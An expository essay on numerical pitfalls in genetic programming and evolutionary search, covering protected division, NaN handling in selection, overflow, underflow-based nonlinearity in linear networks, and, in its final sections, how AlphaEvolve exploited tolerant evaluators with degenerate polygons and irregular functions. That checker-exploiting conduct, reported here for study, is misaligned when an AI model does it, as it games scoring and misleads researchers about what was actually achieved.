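The Python library gplearn widens the protected zone by returning 1 whenever the divisor is within 0.001 of zero. This would keep the term in the table from exceeding 1. But larger numerators can still produce spikes, since 5 divided by slightly more than 0.001 is nearly 5,000. The rule also gives wrong answers when tiny divisors are legitimate, such as lengths under a millimetre expressed in metres. One user calls 0.001 "quite a high value" in the GitHub discussion *Improve closure by returning more reasonable values*. The developer who chose it replies that it came from sample code in a guide to the field and "felt reasonable at the time".

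Ni's doctoral thesis, *Enhancement of Model Generalisation in Multiobjective Genetic Programming* (2013), shows an evolved formula that fits its training points closely but has a huge spike away from them. Ni suspects that division caused many such failures that researchers blamed on a bad run or on overfitting (fitting the noise in the data).

### Interval arithmetic and linear scaling

In *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, Keijzer (2003) proposed checking each formula over the whole range of its inputs. If x lies between 0 and 5, then x − 2.998 lies between −2.998 and 2.002. That range includes zero, so a formula that divides by x − 2.998 could produce a spike, and the evaluator gives it the worst possible score even if no test point is near the spike.

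Keijzer combined this check with linear scaling, which finds the best multiplier and offset for each candidate before measuring its error. If the candidate's outputs are yᵢ with mean ȳ, and the targets are tᵢ with mean t̄, then

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

a = t̄ − bȳ

and the evaluator scores a + by in place of y. Take the points (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7) and the candidate "x", whose outputs are 1, 2 and 3. Scaling gives b = 2 and a = 1, so the candidate fits perfectly. Evolution then has to find only the shape of the curve.

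Scaling can also divide by zero, because the denominator of b is zero when a candidate gives the same output for every input. Pennachin and colleagues avoid this by discarding any candidate whose outputs have a variance below 10⁻⁷ or above 10⁷.

A rerun of Keijzer's 15 test problems used 150 runs for each method. With protected operators, some runs on 12 of the problems produced a winning formula whose mean squared error on the test points was above 100,000. For the function 6 sin(x) cos(y), this happened in 71% of runs. With interval arithmetic and scaling, it happened on only two problems, in 1% and 2% of runs.

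A formula can also fail less spectacularly, by doing worse than one that always returns the average of the targets. These are the percentages of runs that failed in this way on five of the harder problems:

| Function | Protected operators | Interval arithmetic | Affine arithmetic | Affine arithmetic with output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3x sin(2πx), x from −3 to 3 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xy + sin((x − 1)(y − 1)) | 83 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
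| 6 sin(x) cos(y) | 98 | 33 | 43 | 4 |
| 8 ÷ (2 + x² + y²) | 84 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| x³/5 + y³/2 − y − x | 73 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Affine arithmetic refines interval arithmetic by recording which quantities depend on each other, so that x − x is exactly zero. Its ranges are usually narrower, so Pennachin and colleagues could use them for a second check, a limit on each formula's output. If the training targets run from 0 to 10, for example, this limit rejects any formula that might return a value below −5 or above 15.

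Some of the improvement comes from linear scaling, which all three alternatives in the table include. Pennachin and colleagues found that neither scaling nor range checks were reliable alone. However, the output limit raised the typical training error on 6 sin(x) cos(y) from 33% to 53% of the spread of the targets.

Interval arithmetic rejects some good formulas. If x lies between −2 and 2, interval arithmetic treats the two factors in x × x as independent and calculates a range of −4 to 4 for their product. The divisor in 1 ÷ (1 + x × x) then appears to range from −3 to 5, which includes zero, although it is never below 1. A separate squaring operator avoids this problem because interval arithmetic can treat its output as never negative.

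On one of his problems, Keijzer reported that 98% of runs without interval arithmetic failed, whereas the highest failure rate that Pennachin and colleagues found was 7%. They suspect that Keijzer's system failed more often because it was better at making small adjustments to constants, and therefore better at placing a spike exactly between two training points.

Dick tested the function x to the power y, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and only 20 training points. With ordinary division and logarithms, 82 of 100 runs found no meaningful solution, and protected operators also performed badly. Interval arithmetic gave much better results on the test points but slowed learning. Mutation and crossover kept producing formulas that failed the interval check, so part of the population was always useless as parents.

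Dick's remedy was to repair formulas after each change. If a mutation creates a divisor whose range includes zero, the program looks for another operator that gives a valid range, such as multiplication. It then repeats the check at each higher level of the formula. On most of eight further problems, this made evolution faster than using interval arithmetic only to check formulas.

Range checks can also exclude a correct answer. Some of Dick's runs without them found the formula e^(log(x) × y), which equals x^y everywhere except at x = 0. Interval arithmetic always rejects this formula because the range of x includes zero.

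The checks also cannot prevent spikes outside the ranges supplied to them. Dick first estimated most of these ranges from the training data, and three of the eight problems still produced large test errors. When Dick reran the four worst problems with ranges from earlier work or from the entire data set, the destructive errors disappeared. In practice, a researcher would need to know those ranges in advance.

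### A smoother substitute for division

Ni, Drieberg and Rockett (2013), in *The use of an analytic quotient operator in genetic programming*, replaced division with an operator that cannot produce a spike, the analytic quotient:

a ÷ √(1 + b²)

The square root is always at least 1, so the result is never larger in size than a. The four operators compare as follows:

| Calculation | Ordinary floating-point division | Koza's protected division | gplearn's protected division | Analytic quotient |
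|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ÷ 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.90 |
| 6 ÷ −3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1.90 |
| 6 ÷ 0.01 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 6.00 |
| 6 ÷ 0.0001 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 6 ÷ 0 | infinity | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 ÷ 0 | NaN | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The analytic quotient ignores the sign of the divisor, so it is only loosely a form of division. A longer formula can recover the sign by multiplying a by b and then applying the quotient twice with b as the divisor, which gives ab ÷ (1 + b²). For a = 6 and b = −3, the result is −1.8, close to the true answer of −2.

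The operator is also smooth. *Automatic and Exact Differentiation of Genetic Programming Trees* explains that an evolved formula is differentiable if each of its operations is analytic. Protected division does not meet this condition because it is discontinuous at zero.

In the thesis, Ni compared the analytic quotient with protected and ordinary division on six functions of one to five variables. Each comparison used 100 sets of noisy training data and 100,000 test points, enough to detect narrow spikes. The analytic quotient had the lowest average test error on every function in all four versions of the evolutionary algorithm. In one version, formulas evolved with protected division had an average squared error of about 1.3 million on a "ripple" function.

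Judging by Ni's test statistics, the analytic quotient beat protected division in at least 67 of the 100 paired runs on every function in the versions that selected on error alone, and in all 100 on the ripple function in one of those versions. Ni compared the formulas that did best on the test points, so a huge error meant every formula in a final population had failed. The brake programs had similarly converged on a single fault.

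The analytic quotient produced larger formulas, which take longer to run and are harder to read. Ni also found that protected division did less damage when selection favoured short formulas as well as accurate ones. Ni suggested that a short formula is less likely to contain a spike.

That may explain a less favourable result in *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022), which evolved formulas for the forces between atoms. Over 50 runs of each configuration, the analytic quotient generally fitted the training data better than unprotected division but did no better on the test data. Selection in this study also favoured short formulas, with a maximum length of 20.

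Evolutionary search packages still handle division by zero differently. gplearn uses protected division, while HeuristicLab offers the analytic quotient as an alternative.

### When a candidate's score is NaN

Protected division prevents zero divided by zero, which gives NaN (not a number), but a formula can still produce NaN by overflowing to infinity and subtracting one infinity from another. When Ni tried ordinary division, a large fraction of the candidates scored NaN, which disrupted the sorting routine. Ni solved this by giving those candidates a very large error.

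Without such a correction, the winner of a tournament depends on how the programmer writes the comparison as well as on the order of drawing. Suppose that five candidates enter a tournament in which the lowest error should win:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 4 | 9 | NaN | 2 | 7 |

A programmer could write the comparison between each newcomer and the best candidate so far in either of these ways:

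```
if new < best: best = new          # replace if the newcomer is better
unless best <= new: best = new     # replace unless the current best is as good
```

The two lines select the same winner if all the errors are different ordinary numbers, but can select different winners if C is in the tournament. The last column below shows the result if the program instead uses NumPy, Python's main numerical library, to find the position of the smallest of the five errors. NumPy returns the position of the first NaN if there is one.

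| Order of drawing | "If new < best" | "Unless best <= new" | NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, D, B, E | C | D | C |
| A, B, D, E, C | D | C | C |
| D, A, C, B, E | D | E | C |

The third row shows that a NaN can keep the best candidate from winning even when the NaN doesn't win. Under the second rule, C replaces D, the best candidate. B then replaces C, and E replaces B and wins with an error of 7.

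The comparison also determines how fast NaN candidates can spread. If 1% of the population scores NaN, those candidates win about 1% of tournaments under the first rule, and also under the second, where a NaN has to come last to win. Selection therefore tends neither to spread nor to remove them. With NumPy, a NaN candidate wins any tournament that contains one, so NaN candidates can spread as fast as the best candidate normally would.

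gplearn selects parents with these NumPy functions. Its protected operators make NaN scores unlikely, but users can add operators of their own. In the GitHub discussion of protected division, one user gets round the problem by turning NaN scores into infinite errors. Another objects that giving a candidate the worst possible score is much like deleting it, along with any useful parts, and would prefer a penalty that leaves it a small chance of reproducing.

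Other libraries have had related problems. Dantas (2006), in *GPProgramFitnessComparator doing the same comparation twice*, reported a fault in JGAP, a Java library for evolutionary search. One part of a comparison could never take effect, and correcting it would expose a second fault, in which NaN and infinite scores broke the sort. Dantas gave this as an example of a list that should have run from highest to lowest:

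100, 50, 25, 10, NaN, 70, 60, 1, NaN, infinity, 20

The numbers between the NaNs are in order, but the list as a whole is not. A program that kept the first four candidates would keep scores of 25 and 10 and lose 70 and 60. JGAP's developers closed the report as fixed on the day Dantas filed it.

ECJ, a Java toolkit, does not accept NaN or infinity as valid scores, according to the documentation in *Class SimpleFitness*. An older copy of its source code on the HeuristicLab site replaces either value with 0 and issues a warning. ECJ treats higher scores as better, so 0 is a poor score if good candidates get large positive numbers. But if a researcher uses the negative of a candidate's error as its score, 0 is the best possible score, and a candidate that produced NaN would rank ahead of every imperfect one.

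Users of DEAP, a Python library, have also reported NaN values. In *Deadling with Nan in GP* (2016), a user posted output in which the population's average, best and worst scores all became NaN after one generation, alongside warnings about overflow and invalid powers. Another user reported on GitHub, without giving a cause, that the library's record of the best candidates sometimes contained NaN. The values were a nuisance to both users, and neither identified a candidate that had benefited from them, as Feldt's brake programs did.

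Koza decided that division by zero should return 1, and a researcher can take that rule into account when judging a formula. A candidate that wins a tournament with a NaN has benefited from a mistake rather than a deliberate rule, so the researcher has no reason to accept its score.

### Integer overflow inside evolved programs

Integer programs cannot produce NaN, but their results wrap round when they overflow, which evolution can exploit. In 32-bit Java arithmetic, multiplying an even number by −2,147,483,648 gives 0, and multiplying an odd number by it gives −2,147,483,648. A program could therefore distinguish odd numbers from even ones without a remainder operator. Java's specification defines this behaviour, so the program would be correct on any Java implementation. It would fail in Python, where integers do not overflow.

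The usual defence against faulty programs is to penalise those that do not compile or that cause an error when they run. This does not catch integer overflow in Java, which causes no such error. White, Arcuri and Clark used this defence in work from 2011 that evolved C functions. A bibliography of the field calls their penalty a "death penalty" and lists "Java overflow" as a keyword for the work.

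Overflow may also make no difference. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved programs to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The programs could use small constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication and an operator that looked up their earlier answers. Langdon ran ten populations of 50,000 for 1,000 generations and took one program from each. The largest program had 131,159 parts.

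Langdon then altered the intermediate result of each part of each program in turn, on each of the 20 test cases, and recorded whether the final answer changed. In one experiment he added 1 to the intermediate result. In the other he replaced it with a random 32-bit integer, 9,743,720 times in all, and 99.7% of the final answers stayed the same.

Most disturbances died out within a few steps. Some reached a multiplication by zero, which always gives zero. Many more reached the lookup operator, which returned its default value both with and without the disturbance. In eight of the ten programs, fewer than 2% of the positions could affect any answer when Langdon added 1.

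Overflow did not change this pattern. In most programs, adding 1 caused fewer than 1% of the disturbed multiplications to overflow. In the others, 5% to 23% overflowed, but none of the overflows affected the final answer. Random replacements led to overflow more often, in 30% to 65% of cases depending on the program. Few of these replacements affected the output, and overflow had played a part in 1% to 38% of those that did.

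Langdon concludes that overflow is "not important" to whether disturbances die out. This is good evidence that an accidental overflow deep inside a large program is often harmless. It is weaker evidence about overflow that improves a candidate's score, because Langdon disturbed finished programs and did not select among the results. An evolutionary search can keep the rare overflow that raises the score and discard the rest.

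An overflow in the scoring formula would be more dangerous, because it can make absolute errors negative, just as it can squared errors. Langdon's fitness function adds up the absolute differences between a program's answers and the right ones. If an evaluator calculated these differences in 32-bit Java arithmetic, a right answer of 1 and a program's answer of −2,147,483,647 would give a difference of −2,147,483,648. Its absolute value is one too large for the format, so Java's absolute-value function returns the negative number unchanged. This did not happen in Langdon's ten runs, whose final errors were all zero or positive, and an evaluator can prevent it by calculating the differences with 64-bit integers.

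## Linear neural networks that evolution made nonlinear through rounding near zero

*Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, describes a deliberate use of underflow. Foerster trained a neural network made only of linear operations to recognise handwritten digits. In theory, such a network can learn only very simple rules, but this one did better because it worked with numbers so close to zero that the computer rounded many of them to zero.

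### Why linear layers collapse into one

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer calculates weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters. Most networks also apply an activation function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Without an activation function, extra layers add nothing in exact arithmetic. Suppose the first layer turns the inputs x and y into

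p = 2x + y + 1

q = x − y

and the second layer calculates 3p − q + 2. Substituting for p and q gives 5x + 4y + 5, which a single layer could have calculated directly. In matrix notation, with weights W and constants b,

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and repeating this step merges any number of layers into one.

A single linear layer cannot even learn "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. The values of any linear formula at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for exclusive or those totals are 0 and 2.

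### How underflow breaks the rule

The smallest positive normal number in the 32-bit format is 2⁻¹²⁶, and the next is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger. The gap between zero and 2⁻¹²⁶ is therefore 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as wide as the gap just above 2⁻¹²⁶. (OpenAI's post gives 2²⁰, but the format has 23 fraction bits.) Subnormal numbers, which OpenAI calls denormals, usually fill the gap next to zero. If a program switches them off, every result smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude becomes zero.

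Even addition then depends on the order. In one of OpenAI's examples, the three numbers are 2.5m, −1.6m and m, whose exact sum is 1.9m. Adding 2.5m and −1.6m first gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the total is m. Adding −1.6m and m first gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m.

Now let f be a function that divides a number by 2¹²⁵ and then multiplies it by 2¹²⁵. In exact arithmetic f changes nothing. With subnormal numbers off, it returns zero for any input smaller than 0.5 in size, because 0.5 ÷ 2¹²⁵ is exactly m. As a result,

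f(0.3) + f(0.4) = 0 + 0 = 0

f(0.3 + 0.4) = f(0.7) = 0.7

A linear function of this kind would give the same answer both ways, so underflow has turned f into an activation function. It is enough to compute exclusive or. In this invented network, the first layer calculates p = f(x + y) and q = f(0.4x + 0.4y), and the second calculates p − 2.5q:

| x, y | p | q, subnormals off | Output, subnormals off | q, subnormals on | Output, subnormals on |
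|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The network computes exclusive or when subnormal numbers are off, but when they are on, the same parameters give zero for every input, apart from tiny rounding errors.

### The digit experiment

Foerster used MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 512 values each and ten outputs, one for each digit. It had 669,706 parameters, although in exact arithmetic a single layer with 7,850 parameters could compute any function the network could.

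The code divides the first layer's results by 2¹²⁵, keeps the second layer at the same tiny scale, and multiplies the final outputs by 2¹²⁵. The scaling would cancel out in exact arithmetic, but the computer can round values to zero if they would have been below 0.5 at ordinary scale.

Whether subnormal numbers become zero depends on the software. According to OpenAI, the graphics processor and its matrix library, cuBLAS, kept them by default. TensorFlow, the machine-learning library that Foerster used, compiled its own operations with a flag that turns them into zero. The network's matrix multiplications therefore preserved subnormal numbers, but the divisions and additions that followed removed them.

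Foerster trained the network with evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search that suits long lists of numbers. As OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) explains, the program makes perhaps 100 copies of the current parameters and adds random noise to each. It runs every copy, records one score for each, and moves the parameters towards the copies that did well:

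new w = w + α ÷ (nσ) × Σ Aᵢεᵢ

Here w is the list of parameters, n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise and α sets the step size. The noise in copy i is σεᵢ, and Aᵢ is that copy's score relative to the average, in standard deviations. Every copy contributes to the next set of parameters, whereas in tournament selection only the winners do.

OpenAI reported these results:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
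|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (the standard method) | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with values near m | over 99% | 96.7% |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the number of mistakes fell from about 800 to 330. OpenAI did not report a run that used evolution strategies at ordinary scale, which would have separated the effect of underflow from that of the training method. Underflow is still by far the most likely explanation, because a truly linear network can do no better than the best single linear layer, and backpropagation usually gets close to that limit.

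The result had little practical value for recognising digits. Uber reported that evolution strategies could reach 99% accuracy on MNIST with enough computation, but in OpenAI's preliminary tests they were up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on this task.

### Why backpropagation misses the effect

Backpropagation calculates how each parameter affects the error by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between them. The software takes each slope from a formula that assumes exact arithmetic. For f, the slope of the division is 1 ÷ 2¹²⁵ and the slope of the multiplication is 2¹²⁵, so the combined slope is always 1. The formulas therefore omit the effect of rounding, which makes f return zero for both 0.45 and 0.46 and jump to 0.5 when the input reaches 0.5.

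Evolution strategies use only the network's actual outputs. Suppose the input to f is 0.45, and the noise produces one copy of the network where it is 0.35 and another where it is 0.55. Their outputs are 0 and 0.55, which gives an estimated slope of 0.55 ÷ 0.2, or 2.75. The true slope at 0.45 is zero, but the estimate correctly shows that a modest increase in the input would make the output nonzero.

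The noise has to be large enough to carry some values across the threshold. If the copies were at 0.44 and 0.46, both outputs would be zero and the method would detect no difference. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Under mild conditions, if the noise is small enough for the number of parameters, evolution strategies make nearly the same update as a method that follows the local slope. Foerster's network had 1,024 hidden values for every image, so some were probably close to the threshold at any time.

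### Later work on the same principle

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the MNIST result, but several researchers have extended the idea. Tom 7 presented one version, *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference. According to *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025), Tom 7 successfully trained networks with an activation function that was mathematically linear and became nonlinear only through rounding.

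Ordinary rounding can have this effect far from zero. In the 16-bit format, the numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 1 apart, so calculating (x + 1,024) − 1,024 rounds a small positive x to a whole number. For example, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0, and 0.7 becomes 1. This works whether or not subnormal numbers are enabled, but a compiler allowed to rearrange sums could remove the addition and subtraction.

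*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any function of inputs between −1 and 1, some network that relies on floating-point rounding instead of a nonlinear activation function gives the correctly rounded answer for every input. It also proves that programs made only of floating-point additions and multiplications can reproduce any floating-point program that takes finite inputs and eventually stops. The proofs show that such networks exist, but not that training would find them or that they would be small enough to be useful.

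That theorem assumes the machine adds numbers from left to right, but real machines often use other orders. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to any order of addition and to activation functions that the machine calculates slightly inaccurately.

In a practical extension of this work, Sarkar and colleagues, including Foerster, trained a small language model without activation functions, an idea they credit to the 2017 experiment. The model stores its parameters as whole numbers from −127 to 127. When a result falls outside this range, the program clips it to the nearest limit. Clipping makes sums depend on their order. For example, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

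The model learned to predict text one character at a time, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte. A conventional model with the same number of layers, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. Training the evolved model took more than a million noisy copies of it per step and about 180 times as much GPU time as training the conventional one. The evolved model is also a less clean test of nonlinearity from rounding than Foerster's network, because some of its layers multiply intermediate results together or divide them by their average size, which is nonlinear even in exact arithmetic.

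Unlike underflow, however, clipping is an explicit rule of the model, so any machine that follows the rule should get the same answers.

### Programs evolved for limited accuracy

In *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Real, Rossini and colleagues searched for the shortest programs that could approximate functions such as the exponential accurately enough for the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Computers have to approximate these functions by combining basic operations, and traditional methods can reach any accuracy if they use enough of them. But a 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so any further accuracy is wasted.

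The search starts with empty programs and has no built-in mathematics beyond basic arithmetic. It favours programs that no other program beats on both accuracy and number of operations. Mutations insert, delete or reconnect operations at random. A second evolutionary algorithm then tunes the constants in each new program, and the evaluator measures the program's largest error on roughly 10,000 fresh inputs.

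For 2ˣ, the programs only have to cover inputs between 0 and 1, because a computer can calculate 2⁵·³, for example, as 2⁵ × 2⁰·³. Real and colleagues proved these limits on the relative error of their best programs:

| Operations | Largest possible relative error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0415 |
| 4 | 0.00031 |
| 6 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The ten-operation program is more than a million times as accurate as earlier approximations of that length. It uses seven operations to approximate the eighth root of 2ˣ and three to square the result three times. For x = 1, the first seven give about 1.0905, and the squarings give 1.1892, 1.4142 and 2. For the error function, which is important in statistics, a traditional method remained better than evolution at high accuracy.

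None of these gains comes from rounding. The proofs use interval arithmetic to bound each formula's error in exact arithmetic, so the bounds don't depend on the computer, though each machine will add its own rounding errors.

In another experiment, the evaluator ran the candidates in 32-bit arithmetic on Intel Skylake processors and rewarded speed instead of brevity. Rounding now affected the scores, so the search could, for example, distinguish a ÷ b from the less accurate (1 ÷ b) × a. The best program for 2ˣ was more than three times as fast as the best conventional one. Real and colleagues proved that its error was always less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, partly by checking all of the roughly one billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1.

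The extra speed came from a quirk of the compiler. When it found a long block of operations, it added code to divide the work among processor cores, and for such a simple function this code took more time than it saved. The compiler split the evolved program into two shorter blocks and left the extra code out. A programmer would have needed to understand the compiler's internal rules to do this on purpose.

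### Scores that depend on the machine

Feldt's brake programs scored well because the simulator did not detect that they had failed to brake. In the experiments here, the unusual arithmetic or compilation is part of how the candidate itself works, and the researchers wanted the search to use it. Foerster's network did label 96.7% of the test images correctly, and the evolved exponential did run faster, but these results hold only on machines that behave like the one used in the search.

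On a system that keeps subnormal numbers, Foerster's network would be almost perfectly linear. Its accuracy might then fall well below the ordinary linear network's 92%, because evolution chose its parameters for arithmetic that rounds those numbers to zero. OpenAI did not report testing this.

Real and colleagues ran their fast program on five other types of Intel and AMD processor, and it was at least 80% faster than the best conventional program on each. But all of these tests used the same compiler, so a new version with different rules could remove much of the advantage. Their software turned subnormal numbers into zero during the search. They recognised that this could affect the results and allowed for it in their final tests.

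Such differences between machines are still common. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), from the documentation for a machine-learning library, states that a GPU and a CPU can give different results for identical inputs. On AMD's MI200 GPUs, the 16-bit matrix instructions turn subnormal numbers into zero, while the other AMD GPUs that PyTorch supports keep them. Losing these small values can prevent some conventional networks from learning in 16-bit arithmetic, so PyTorch uses alternative calculations during backpropagation by default.

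For most programs, it hardly matters whether subnormal numbers are treated as zero. *Subnormal Floats and IWAE* (2024) describes solving a problem by telling PyTorch to treat them this way, and calls the resulting errors often negligible. An easy way to test whether an evolved network relies on subnormal numbers is to run it once with them on and once with them off, and see whether its answers change.

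## Mathematical constructions that passed because the checker allowed small errors

Foerster's network worked only on machines that rounded numbers in a certain way. Whether a mathematical construction is valid doesn't depend on the machine that checks it. Two circles, for example, either overlap or they don't. But a program that checks a construction in floating point usually has to accept small errors, and a search can use that allowance to score well with invalid constructions. The best-documented cases come from AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025.

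### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is a form of genetic programming in which a language model makes the mutations. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The user writes an evaluator and supplies a few simple programs to start from.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs and passes them to the language model, with any advice from the user.
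3. The language model writes altered versions of them.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores what it produces.
5. The programs with the highest scores become the parents for the next round.

When the goal was only to find a good construction, the programs were search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and was scored on the best one it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of constructions. This also creates millions of chances to hit a fault in the scoring code.

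The language model can also read about a tolerance instead of discovering it by trial and error. One test problem was to stack n blocks of width 1 so that they extend as far as possible over the edge of a table. The greatest overhang is half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The scoring code required the centre of mass of the whole stack to be inside the table's edge by more than a tolerance T. But at each higher level, it let the centre of mass of the blocks above lie up to T past the edge of the supporting block.

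The evolved program's code referred to the tolerance by name, but the program did not exploit it to inflate its score. It used the correct formula and then moved every block back by 2T, which was enough to pass the first test. With four or more blocks, a program could have used the slack at the higher levels to score above the true maximum by up to T × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − 2).

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in a problem's set-up instead of solving it, but they do not say how many runs it affected. Terence Tao, one of the four authors, writes in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that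 AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in their checking code. Some exploits used degenerate constructions, and others took advantage of scoring that was too lenient towards approximate solutions.

### Why a strict test rejects touching circles

Suppose two circles of radius 0.2 have centres at (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5). The centres are 0.4 apart and the radii add up to 0.4, so the circles touch without overlapping. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, 0.7 − 0.3 gives 0.39999999999999997, while 0.2 + 0.2 gives 0.4, so a strict test would reject the circles as overlapping.

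The best constructions often contain many exact contacts. The best known packing of 26 circles in a square, for example, has 78 points where a circle touches another circle or a side of the square. A strict floating-point test would probably reject that packing because of a rounding error at one of these points. It would also favour looser packings with small gaps, which have lower scores.

Evaluators therefore usually accept a small overlap. Problems that require exact equality, such as placing points at equal distances, need a tolerance even more.

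### Four vertices at the same distance

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon, meaning one without dents, has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it, though that distance may differ from vertex to vertex. Erdős originally asked about three equidistant vertices, and other mathematicians found counterexamples to that version. The version with four is open.

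Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for such a polygon. According to Tao, the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve soon exploited this by placing many of the points so close together that the evaluator treated different distances as equal.

Tao does not give the tolerance, but an invented example with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ shows how this works. Take an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and replace each corner with a row of four points. Neighbouring points in a row are 10⁻⁹ apart, and the row bends outward very slightly to keep the polygon convex. The result has 12 vertices but looks exactly like a triangle. If each row cuts its corner off evenly, the distances from a vertex at one corner to the four points at the next are about

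1, 1.0000000005, 1.0000000010 and 1.0000000015.

The largest difference is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, well within the tolerance. The same is true for all 12 vertices, so the evaluator would accept the polygon as an answer to Erdős's question.

A stricter tolerance would not solve the problem. If it were 10⁻¹², the search could place the points 10⁻¹³ apart, because 64-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Even a test that required identical computed distances could accept distances that differ. If two points are 1 apart, moving one of them by 10⁻⁹ at right angles to the line between them changes the distance by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small to change the stored value.

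Georgiev and colleagues changed the score instead. They rescaled each polygon so that its greatest width was 1. For each vertex, the evaluator sorted the distances to all the others and took the four consecutive distances that were closest together. If d is their average, the error is the largest of the ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d. The evaluator then divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side:

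vertex score = error ÷ (shortest side)²

With a shortest side of 10⁻⁹, the divisor is 10⁻¹⁸, so the 12-point polygon would score about 10¹⁸, where a low score is good.

Taken literally, this formula is flawed because it gives an error of 1, not 0, when the distances are equal. A genuine solution with a shortest side of 0.1 would score 100, while a regular pentagon, whose distances are far from equal, would score about 3.4 and rank ahead of it. The code may have subtracted 1 from the ratio. A genuine solution would then get the ideal score of zero, but the 12-point polygon would still score about 750 million.

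Squaring the shortest side also makes sense in that version. If a search spreads the points of a row sideways, as seen from another corner, their distances from that corner differ roughly in proportion to the square of the spacing. So if the checker divided by the spacing alone, the search would still score better by moving the points closer together.

With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distance, but none with four.

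### Integrals, grids and straight lines

Many mathematical conditions apply to infinitely many points, but an evaluator can test only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues name this as one source of cheating. In their example, a function must be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it only at certain points.

The first problem given to AlphaEvolve concerned a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals (areas under curves) numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

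They do not describe these functions, but it is easy to construct one that a simple integrator would get wrong. Suppose the evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A spike 1,000 units high and a millionth of a unit wide has an area of 0.001. If it is centred on one of those points, it adds 1 to the estimate, which is 1,000 times its true area. This is the reverse of the evolved formulas with protected division, whose spikes fell between the training points.

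A similar problem arises with polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. Mathematicians have long looked for ones whose size changes as little as possible as z moves round the unit circle in the complex plane. Consider

p(z) = 1 + z − z² + z³

A polynomial with four such coefficients has a typical size of √4 = 2 on the circle, so the table shows each size divided by 2. A polynomial with the same size all around the circle would score 1 at every point.

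| Angle of z | Size of p(z) ÷ 2 |
|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | 1 |
| 45° and 315° | 0.54 |
| 135° and 225° | 1.31 |

An evaluator that sampled only the four points in the first row would give this polynomial a perfect score. To save time, Georgiev and colleagues sampled the circle at a limited number of points during their search, then checked the results on a finer grid. They do not report an exploit in this case.

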